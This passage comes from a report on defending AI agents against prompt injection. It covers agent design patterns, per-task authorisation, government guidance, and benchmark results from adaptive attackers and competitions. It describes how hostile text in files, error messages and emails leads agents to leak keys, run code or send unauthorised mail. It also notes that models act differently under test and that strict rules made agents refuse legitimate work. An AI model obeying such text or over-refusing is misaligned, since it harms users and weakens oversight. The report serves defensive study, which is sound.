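| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a limited answer | Distort the answer about its own document | Tasks that can't be split into separate documents |
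| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside content for a model that has them | Make the values it returns false | Some simplicity, and a planner that can respond to what it finds |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Make the values in the program false | Tasks whose steps the model can't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text, such as the user's prompt, before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier steps | Answers that take account of the removed text |

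The last pattern mainly deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The software turns the request into a search for current offers, then removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

The map-reduce pattern works well for processing invoices. In an example from the paper, an agent finds this month's invoices among a set of files and emails them to the accounts department. An unrestricted agent might follow instructions hidden in a malicious file and send other documents to the attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can at most get a malicious file included in the email, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

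How much usefulness an agent loses under a pattern depends on the task. The researchers think that an assistant for mail and calendars would lose little by planning its actions in advance, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. That seems right for telling colleagues about a holiday, but less convincing for the joinery firm, where the right next step may depend on whether a supplier is new or a bill looks wrong.

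Coding agents lose far more from such limits. In the safest design the researchers offer, a quarantined model turns outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, perhaps with each name limited to 30 characters. The agent therefore never sees the explanations and examples that programmers often rely on to learn unfamiliar code. The researchers also consider less strict measures, such as asking the user to approve risky actions, but note that an agent could hide a harmful step inside code that looks normal.

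The patterns don't remove every weakness, and the researchers recommend combining them. They also recommend building agents for particular uses instead of one agent for everything. That advice conflicts with how OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants such as dots and Duet, whose appeal is that one assistant can help with most of a person's work. An assistant could still use a restricted design for certain jobs, such as paying invoices, and a freer one for research that doesn't involve private accounts. But a user's request may need both at once.

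### Giving an agent access for one task

All of these designs work better when the agent starts with less access. Least privilege is the old security rule that a program should get only the access its current task needs. The joinery firm's agent breaks this rule because its standing permissions go far beyond what it needs to make Friday's three payments.

A valid login isn't enough because authentication establishes only who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether they may do what they are asking. In its guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI likewise says that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions an agent may take.

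In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on this problem. They argue that software should check each tool call as it happens against what the user delegated, rather than rely on one broad permission granted at the start. They also want companies to be able to trace every important action to a person, who can dispute it afterwards. They found few documented systems that do all of this reliably.

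One way to check each tool call is to compare it with a narrow permission based on the user's request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that issues a short-lived certificate for each request. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the system hides the tool for exporting them, even though the agent's credential allows exports. If a user asks to enter 23.50, the system rejects an entry of 2,350. Attachments, web pages and the agent's memory can't widen the certificate, because the system bases it only on the user's own message.

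Requests with several stages need several certificates. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate allows only searching and reading. After the user chooses a record, the system issues a second certificate that allows only deleting that record.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with real language models, and the system carried out no unsafe action. It accepted some actions that went beyond the request, at rates between 9% and 27%, but only as drafts that it did not carry out. Removing those drafts made the system considerably less useful. The tests were mostly synthetic, and Zhu and Wang identify the precision of the certificates as the main remaining problem. For example, if the joinery firm's owner asks her agent to pay this week's invoices without naming a supplier or an amount, the certificate could rule out changes to bank details but couldn't determine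 how much to pay.

Checking calls one by one can also miss a harmful combination. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a tool that connects to the internet, which is normal when a user asks about the weather but risky just after the agent has read private files. The system checks each call against fixed rules that take earlier calls into account. It judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but did much worse without the rules about combinations. The same approach was right only 88% of the time when used to decide which of 16 tools were safe to install. The rules rely on facts gathered about each tool, which may be incomplete.

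### Keys that an agent can't give away

Narrow permissions help less if an attacker can steal the credential and use it elsewhere. Ganesan proposes an Agent Authenticator, based on the passkeys that people now use instead of passwords. A passkey is a secret key that a phone or computer keeps in secure hardware. The browser determines which website may use it, so a fake site can't trick the user into giving it away. Ordinary passkeys don't suit agents because a person must approve each use, for example with a fingerprint.

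In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent, which never holds the keys itself. The joinery firm's owner would first use her passkey to sign a mandate listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, which of those actions need her fresh approval, and when the permission expires. The authenticator checks every request against the mandate before signing it.

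The harness, not the model, identifies the connected service to the authenticator, so a manipulated model can't use the bank's key on a fake banking site. For a risky action, the authenticator sends a description to the owner's phone, and the owner's approval covers only that action. The service then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it on another computer.

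Each agent would have its own key for each service, and so a separate identity. A bank could tell the agent's payments from its owner's, and the owner could cancel the agent's access without changing her own login. If the agent passed part of its work to a second agent, the second would get permissions no broader than the first agent's. An agent running in the cloud would receive keys for a single task.

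Ganesan compares the design with five groups of incidents from 2025 and 2026. The last column gives his own judgement of what would have happened.

| Incident | What happened | Underlying problem | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP injection | A hostile message in a public project led an agent to publish material from private ones | One token covered every project the user could reach | Contained |
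| Comment and Control | Hostile text hijacked several coding agents, which leaked secret keys | The keys were available to the agents | Blocked |
| Coding-agent exploits | Hostile project files exposed tokens and defeated agents' safeguards | The safeguards ran inside the agents they were meant to limit | Contained |
| Nx "s1ngularity" | Malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Any program on the machine could read the credentials | Blocked |
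| Shai-Hulud | A worm stole developers' tokens and spread through the packages they maintained | The tokens lasted a long time and worked from any computer | Blocked |

Broad, reusable credentials often made the attacks in these incidents worse. In the last two, the attackers didn't need to fool an agent to steal credentials, although the Nx attackers used AI tools already on the victims' machines to search for them. Better credentials would therefore also protect developers from ordinary malicious software. But Ganesan hasn't built the authenticator, and he chose incidents that illustrate different failures, so the table presents an argument about the design without testing it.

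Ganesan also accepts that hostile text could still misuse any service that the mandate allows. If the owner's mandate let the agent pay three named suppliers up to £2,000 each until Friday evening, the bank would refuse to pay the stranger's account or the false invoice for £2,840. But it would still pay a false invoice for £1,990, or make a second payment of £1,840 to the timber merchant. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main gaps in current systems. To close this gap, the bank or the authenticator would have to keep a running total, and the owner would have to decide in advance how much the agent should spend in a normal week.

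## The case for keeping agents to low-risk work

The designs in the previous section are meant to make agents safe enough to handle private mail or payments, but several governments advise organisations not to give agents that kind of work yet. Their main statement is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of these five countries.

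The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

They recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but draw no exact line between low and high risk. By these tests, an agent that sorts the joinery firm's invoices into folders does low-risk work, since the owner can undo a mistake in a minute, but an agent that pays the invoices does not. Sensitivity is a separate test and, read strictly, it would keep the agent out of the inbox, because the owner's private messages are there too.

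The rest of the guidance is less strict. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, then giving agents more access and autonomy as evaluations justify it. They also explain when a person should approve high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect agents to attempt some. CISA's own summary (2026) repeats the advice against broad access but omits the sentence about low-risk tasks. The agencies seem to intend low-risk work as a starting point rather than a permanent limit. But they set no test for when security practice is mature enough to move on, so a cautious company could wait indefinitely while a developer claims that it already is.

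### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can see everyone's meetings, not just its user's |
| Design and configuration | The system's set-up leaves gaps | A support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one component can keep using them |
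| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connected agents and tools spread each other's failures | A planning fault makes agents pass tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate records don't show which one made the mistake |

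The purchasing agent mentioned earlier, whose output other agents stopped checking, comes from the agencies' scenario on privilege. The company gives this agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, gains all of the agent's access, including its power to change contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because its records show a trusted agent doing its usual work. A tool that looks low-risk can therefore become dangerous when a powerful agent relies on it.

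In the scenario on behaviour, an agent installs security updates on a company's devices and can change almost any file on them. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The employee needed no stolen credential or hidden text. As with Hardy's compiler, the program used its own authority for someone who lacked it. Keeping agents in environments where they can't alter logs, as the agencies recommend, would have prevented the loss even if the agent had tried to delete them.

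All these scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies give no incident counts or measured failure rates, so the guidance is best read as the shared judgement of six organisations with long experience in computer security.

### Why the agencies advise waiting

The agencies say the tools and standards for securing agents are immature. Existing catalogues of threats mostly cover weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks that only agents make possible. Tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and capture only part of what happens in real use. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. A company that tests an agent before connecting it to the bank may therefore overestimate how much it has learned about the agent's behaviour.

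Failures can also combine in ways that are hard to predict. In the agencies' scenario on structure, an overloaded group of agents produces false results, which other agents accept. One agent then chooses a malicious tool, whose instructions spread through the group and expose private data. Checking each part separately would miss this failure. A system with 10 connected parts has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and one with 20 has 190 (*n*(*n* − 1)/2), not counting failures that involve three or more parts. The agencies recommend methods from safety engineering that examine the whole system, including the people in it.

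Responsibility is also harder to trace. An agent can act differently on two identical requests, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake. Its records can be very long and still omit what a tool did outside the monitored system. If the joinery firm's agent paid a stranger, the owner could find out why only by checking the agent's own record of which email supplied the account number.

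These are good reasons to begin with small tasks, but success at them is limited evidence that an agent is ready for larger ones. Small tasks can reveal ordinary mistakes, such as a misread date, but they reveal much less about how the agent would handle attacks. Thieves have little reason to attack an agent that only sorts invoices, so a year without theft would be almost no evidence that the agent would be safe once it could pay invoices.

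### Agents that inspect hostile code

Even a task that sounds cautious, such as checking software for security flaws, can be risky for an agent. Programmers often build on free software written by strangers, and an agent can check it before they use it. On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published *Friendly Fire*, in which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested such agents. They hid instructions in a copy of an ordinary software library and asked coding agents to assess its security. The agents ran a hostile program on the user's computer without asking for approval.

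ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the demonstrated attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products were in modes that let them approve their own commands. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, told ITPro that the attack worked on all four models without changes, which he took as a sign of a structural weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to ITPro before it published.

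The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against companies. The tests also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Milanov and Khlaaf's broader argument doesn't depend on particular models. Like David C, they trace the weakness to the design of language models, and they conclude that better training won't fix it.

Their advice is stricter than the agencies'. They recommend against using agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, they advise against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. They also advise against agents that read untrusted data if their output informs a security decision, even if the agents can't act themselves. They don't think human approval solves the problem, because a hurried programmer may approve a harmful command without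 understanding it.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees about the weakness but not the conclusion. He told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, that the fault lies in a common set-up in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can access a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to guard it. Separating these powers would remove the danger he describes. For example, a reviewer that can read code but not run it could not launch a hostile program.

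Such a reviewer could still wrongly report that a hostile library is safe, which is why the institute's advice covers output as well as actions. If the agent replaces a careful human review, a false report makes the company less safe. But if nobody would have checked the library, an unreliable review may still help by catching some flaws, as long as programmers don't treat a clean report as proof of safety.

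Agents can also bring in untrusted code during ordinary programming. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a field test by an Israeli start-up. Its researchers examined 8,265 files that large companies and defence contractors publish on their websites for AI systems to read. In 120 of them, about 1.5%, they found references to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered, so anyone could claim them. They claimed a few and put up packages that would contact the researchers' server when run, and the first contact came within an hour.

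### Advice to block or restrict agents

In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner went further than the agencies. Its analysts told heads of security to "block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists their reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen credentials and wrong purchases. The analysts also feared that employees would have the browser complete their security training.

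Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn this advice. But developers are now building browsing into their assistants, so a company that blocks a list of browsers could miss an agent that does the same things inside an approved product.

Official warnings have focused on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In May 2026 Singapore's media regulator warned against giving it unrestricted access to sensitive files and working business systems, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026). Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advised individuals not to run the open-source version on devices that hold sensitive data. Germany's federal security office said only IT experts should use OpenClaw,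 according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*.

The advice closest to the joinery owner's situation came on 6 November 2026, after Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* reports that three government bodies told consumers to keep personal agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts. They suggested trying an agent on a secondary email account first, with read-only access where possible. They also warned users to set limits through an app's permissions, because an agent may not always follow limits set only in the chat. Users remain responsible for what their agents do and may be legally liable.

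### The value of sensitive work

One objection is that these limits exclude the work agents are most useful for. Customers pay for finished work, as the revenue figures showed, and many valuable tasks involve money or private records. Banks want agents to do such work. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Singapore's central bank and a group of financial firms proposed a framework for checking agents' actions as they happen. The firms need automatic checks because agents act too fast for people to intervene. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025) likewise covers agents that sign up new clients and detect fraud.

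So Singapore tells consumers to keep agents out of their bank accounts while helping banks use them. This is consistent if risk depends on the safeguards around a task as well as the task itself, since a bank, unlike a consumer, can employ specialists to build controls. These documents are evidence of demand, but they do not show that agents are more useful in sensitive work or that the proposed checks are effective.

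How much users lose under the limits also depends on whether the risky step can be separated from the rest of the task. Suppose the joinery owner spends 45 minutes on Fridays finding, checking and entering invoices, and 15 minutes paying them. An agent that prepares the payments and leaves her to make them would save three-quarters of the time. She would still have to take each account number from her own records, because the agent's draft could contain the stranger's number. This arrangement gives the agent access to her mail and accounts, so it fits only the looser reading of the guidance. Other tasks, such as blocking a fraudulent card payment within seconds, can't wait for a person.

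### Agents for defenders

Another objection is that attackers use AI, so defenders who avoid it will fall behind. The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes much of this case in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, which it published without the other five agencies. The centre argues that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that organisations that don't improve their defences will remain vulnerable. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA (2026), also calls for defenders to develop the ability to face "machine-speed threats".

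In one of the Australian scenarios, an organisation's red team gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to study its systems. The model finds that a harmless-looking setting, an excessive permission and a small software flaw could together let an intruder take control. Finding such combinations by hand would take much longer.

This seems to conflict with the joint guidance, in which the same centre advises never granting agents broad access. The conflict is smaller if the model can only read data, and the scenario describes analysis rather than action. Even then, the model would hold information about the organisation's weaknesses that would be useful to an attacker. Elsewhere in the paper, the centre asks for human approval of high-impact changes and would let AI act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. AI Now would reject even this arrangement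 in cyber defence, because people may approve actions they don't understand.

The evidence that AI helps defenders is strongest for finding flaws. ITPro reports that OpenAI claims one of its models found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the Australian centre points out that finding flaws doesn't by itself make an organisation safer, since someone still has to decide which ones matter and fix them. The centre's own scenarios are hypothetical, and it tells buyers to ask for measured results, such as how much faster a tool detects attacks in real use, rather than rely on vendors' claims or demonstrations.

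### Staff who use agents anyway

A ban can also push employees towards agents that their employer doesn't know about. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology is already part of everyday work software. This is an opinion piece, but *Technical Advisory*, from the security company Bitdefender, gives some evidence that personal agents reach workplaces. It reports a "visible spillover" of OpenClaw into corporate networks, and malicious campaigns that spread through OpenClaw's public add-on registry.

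Bitdefender sells protection against such threats. Its data also can't show that bans cause the problem, because employees might install OpenClaw just as often where employers allow other agents. Settling the question would require comparing similar companies with and without bans. The objection also applies less to the six agencies than to Gartner, because the agencies allow low-risk use, so employers could still offer an approved agent.

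Singapore's government is trying that approach with its own staff. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that the government is building a registry of who owns each agent and what the agent does. It is also putting together a set of approved AI tools. If the tools are good enough, officers will have less reason to bring their own. The registry would also help address the agencies' worry about accountability, although it can record only the agents that officers register.

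## Can models learn to ignore hostile instructions?

How much an agent can safely do depends partly on how often its model follows hostile instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist such instructions and report large improvements, while the AI Now Institute expects the weakness to persist despite better training. Published tests give some support to both views, because a model that almost never fails against one attacker can fail most of the time against a better one.

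### What the newest models score

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that they release with new models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to break AI models. Gray Swan built it with model developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. The benchmark contains about 1,800 of the contestants' attacks that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking data or making a payment, while it writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen.

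According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an 8.5% chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, Anthropic reported rates of 1.0% over 15 attempts and 0.1% for a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a computer through the screen, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%. Among the other developers' models that Anthropic listed, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

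OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off the safeguards it designed for prompt injection, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably a real lead on this benchmark. Other published rates are harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that Meta tested its separate protective tools on a public set of 97 tasks, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. That result doesn't show how well Meta's models resist attacks without the tools.

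OpenAI also attacks its models with its own automated attacker, whose indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker of the same family, so this test resembles the training more closely than Gray Swan's does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into the chat much better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

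Prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's models clearly became less successful over 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 more in resisting prompt injection than in other areas of agent safety. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. In a similar test in September, attackers succeeded in 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, but a fall that large is hard to explain except by better models.

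The same model can also score differently when the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attackers with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Two months later Anthropic reported 4.8%, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test. It had also changed how its other classifiers took part, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

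### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test as developers learn to resist it. Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", so it also tests its models with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises against the particular defence it faces. For this it uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic measures both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

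| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
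| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards here are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, Anthropic added the auto mode classifier, which checks the agent's actions.

The two rows on coding differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. With no safeguards, the stronger version succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5, while the original succeeded in less than 3%. Seven months earlier, VentureBeat had reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. Newer models didn't necessarily become less safe at coding, since a success rate near zero may mean either that a model is hard to fool or that it hasn't yet faced a strong enough attack.

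Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive". The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker rarely knows exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts might attract attention. This objection is fair for a firm with unusual software, but weaker for a product such as Duet, because an attacker can subscribe and practise on their own account.

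In the coding tests, a safeguard against dangerous hacking left agents using Fable 5.1 more exposed to hostile instructions. When a classifier suspects that a request involves such hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it in place of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the original Shade test. In the stronger test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8 and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests, perhaps including the most dangerous ones. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

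The perfect score in browsing also needs care. Anthropic's testers wrote the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them, so nobody revised them to defeat Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Even against attacks of this kind, no failures in 110 scenarios would be unsurprising if the true share of vulnerable scenarios were as high as about 3%. (When a test finds no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.)

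### Why a low rate can mislead

In late 2025 Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate in its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk". At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). An attacker who emailed the joinery firm once a day would make that many attempts in a little over three months.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model at one, ten and 100 attempts, which can be checked against the formula. Anthropic's coding tests with the original Shade allow the same check.

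| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78% |

In every row, repeated attempts raised the success rate by less than they would have if the attempts were independent. The most likely reason is that scenarios differ. An attack may work easily in some and hardly ever in others, so extra attempts mostly repeat successes where the agent is weak. Because the formula uses the average rate, it overstates the risk to a user whose set-up is strong and understates it for one whose set-up is weak.

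Attempts can also depend on each other. An attacker who sees why one failed can write a better one, so the success rate climbs faster than the formula predicts.

An attacker also doesn't need to target the same victim repeatedly. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could reach every agent that summarises them. At a 1% success rate, the attacker can expect ten victims, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the agents all run the same model, however, they may fail together, so most emails might fool none of them while one that works fools hundreds.

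Whether an attack succeeds also depends on where the agent encounters the hostile text. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied coding agents that call software run by another team. When a call fails, the software returns an error message, and the agent tries to fix whatever the message describes. The researchers tested the same hostile text in three places. Against GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded 8.9% of the time in a debugging file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message returned in response to the agent's own action. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

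A coding agent has good reason to act on error messages, since much of its job is to fix errors. For the joinery firm, the equivalent would be a message from its accounting software saying that a supplier's record needs changing before the agent can enter the bill. A benchmark that hides attacks only in documents would miss most of this weakness. Fu and colleagues also attacked two finished products and succeeded 61.3% of the time with Codex and 58.7% with Claude Code. A general warning in the agent's instructions made little difference. Strict rules stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

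### Competitions and stronger tests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest public competition up to that time for attacking AI agents. Contestants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks, only about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. But when the researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

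The 2026 competition tested indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues report in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model, at rates that ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

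These averages include beginners' attempts and idle guesses, so they are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. They are better evidence of how the models rank, because every model faced contestants with the same incentives. Gray Swan works with the developers it tests, which is a possible conflict of interest, though it has published results that reflect badly on all of them.

Published defences have done worse than models in such tests. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. They included special training, filters and ways of marking outside text, such as spotlighting, which Google uses in Chrome.

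The researchers tested 12 defences with methods that revise an attack after every failure, using automated search, reinforcement learning and, where they could see inside the model, its internal calculations. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human testers defeated all 12 in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund. The defences had done better in their original tests because those tests mostly used fixed attacks.

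This is strong evidence against trusting a defence that its designers have tested only on old attacks. It is weaker evidence about products such as ChatGPT, which combine several defences and let the company watch for repeated attempts. The researchers also had more computing power and closer access than most criminals would.

### Emails that lie about permission

Most of these tests measure whether a model obeys an order it should ignore. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the harder problem is judging whether an action is appropriate. They base this on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether information should be passed on depends on its sender, recipient, subject and type, and on the conditions under which it is shared. A patient's test results may properly go to her doctor but not to her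 employer. The same five factors can determine whether an agent should act on a request, and an attacker can lie about any of them.

The researchers built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one, the sender claims that the reader's assistant already has permission to reply, for example under company policy. In the other, the sender makes no such claim and may just say that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither contains the kind of command that filters usually look for.

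They first ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, on all 8,400 emails. They scored each version by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59.

The test was bound to be hard because the researchers had told the model that wrote the emails to keep the wording of each pair alike. The classifiers were also given only the email, although the right reply depends on what the user asked for. The result therefore shows the limits of filters that check incoming mail without access to the user's request, as many do, but it doesn't show that classifiers fail against ordinary attacks.

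Next, the researchers tested whether safety training helps. They compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. Each model acted as an email assistant that could send messages. In half the tests, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email.

| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 sent a reply | SecAlign sent a reply |
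|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Replies wanted | Either | Over 97% | Over 99% |

SecAlign, the model trained for defence, sent far more unauthorised replies than Llama 3.3, which lacked that training. The false claim had little effect, raising the rate by only about four percentage points for Llama 3.3 and three for SecAlign. Both models mostly ignored the limits of the user's request, whatever the email said. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training taught it to resist command-like text, or assumed a simpler situation in which an assistant never acts on outside content. In this test, the assistant's instructions allowed it to act on such content where appropriate.

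SecAlign also became worse at reporting attacks. The researchers gave both models 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Training a model to ignore hostile text can therefore make it less likely to warn the user. These results concern one open model and one training method, and Anthropic or OpenAI may train their models differently.

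In the third experiment, a model improved the emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote attacks on an assistant that also ran on Sonnet 4.6, and a judge model explained each failure. The attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios, and in every scenario the user had asked for no replies. The original emails had worked 0.67% of the time. The improved ones worked in 96.7% of scenarios, and the attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time.

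If the attacker had only repeated the original emails, 45 independent attempts would have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios. The attacker's other successes came from more convincing lies. The successful emails usually contained false evidence that the user had already agreed, which the assistant treated as the user's own word. The best emails also worked on models they were not written for, fooling Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% and GPT-5.4 63.3%.

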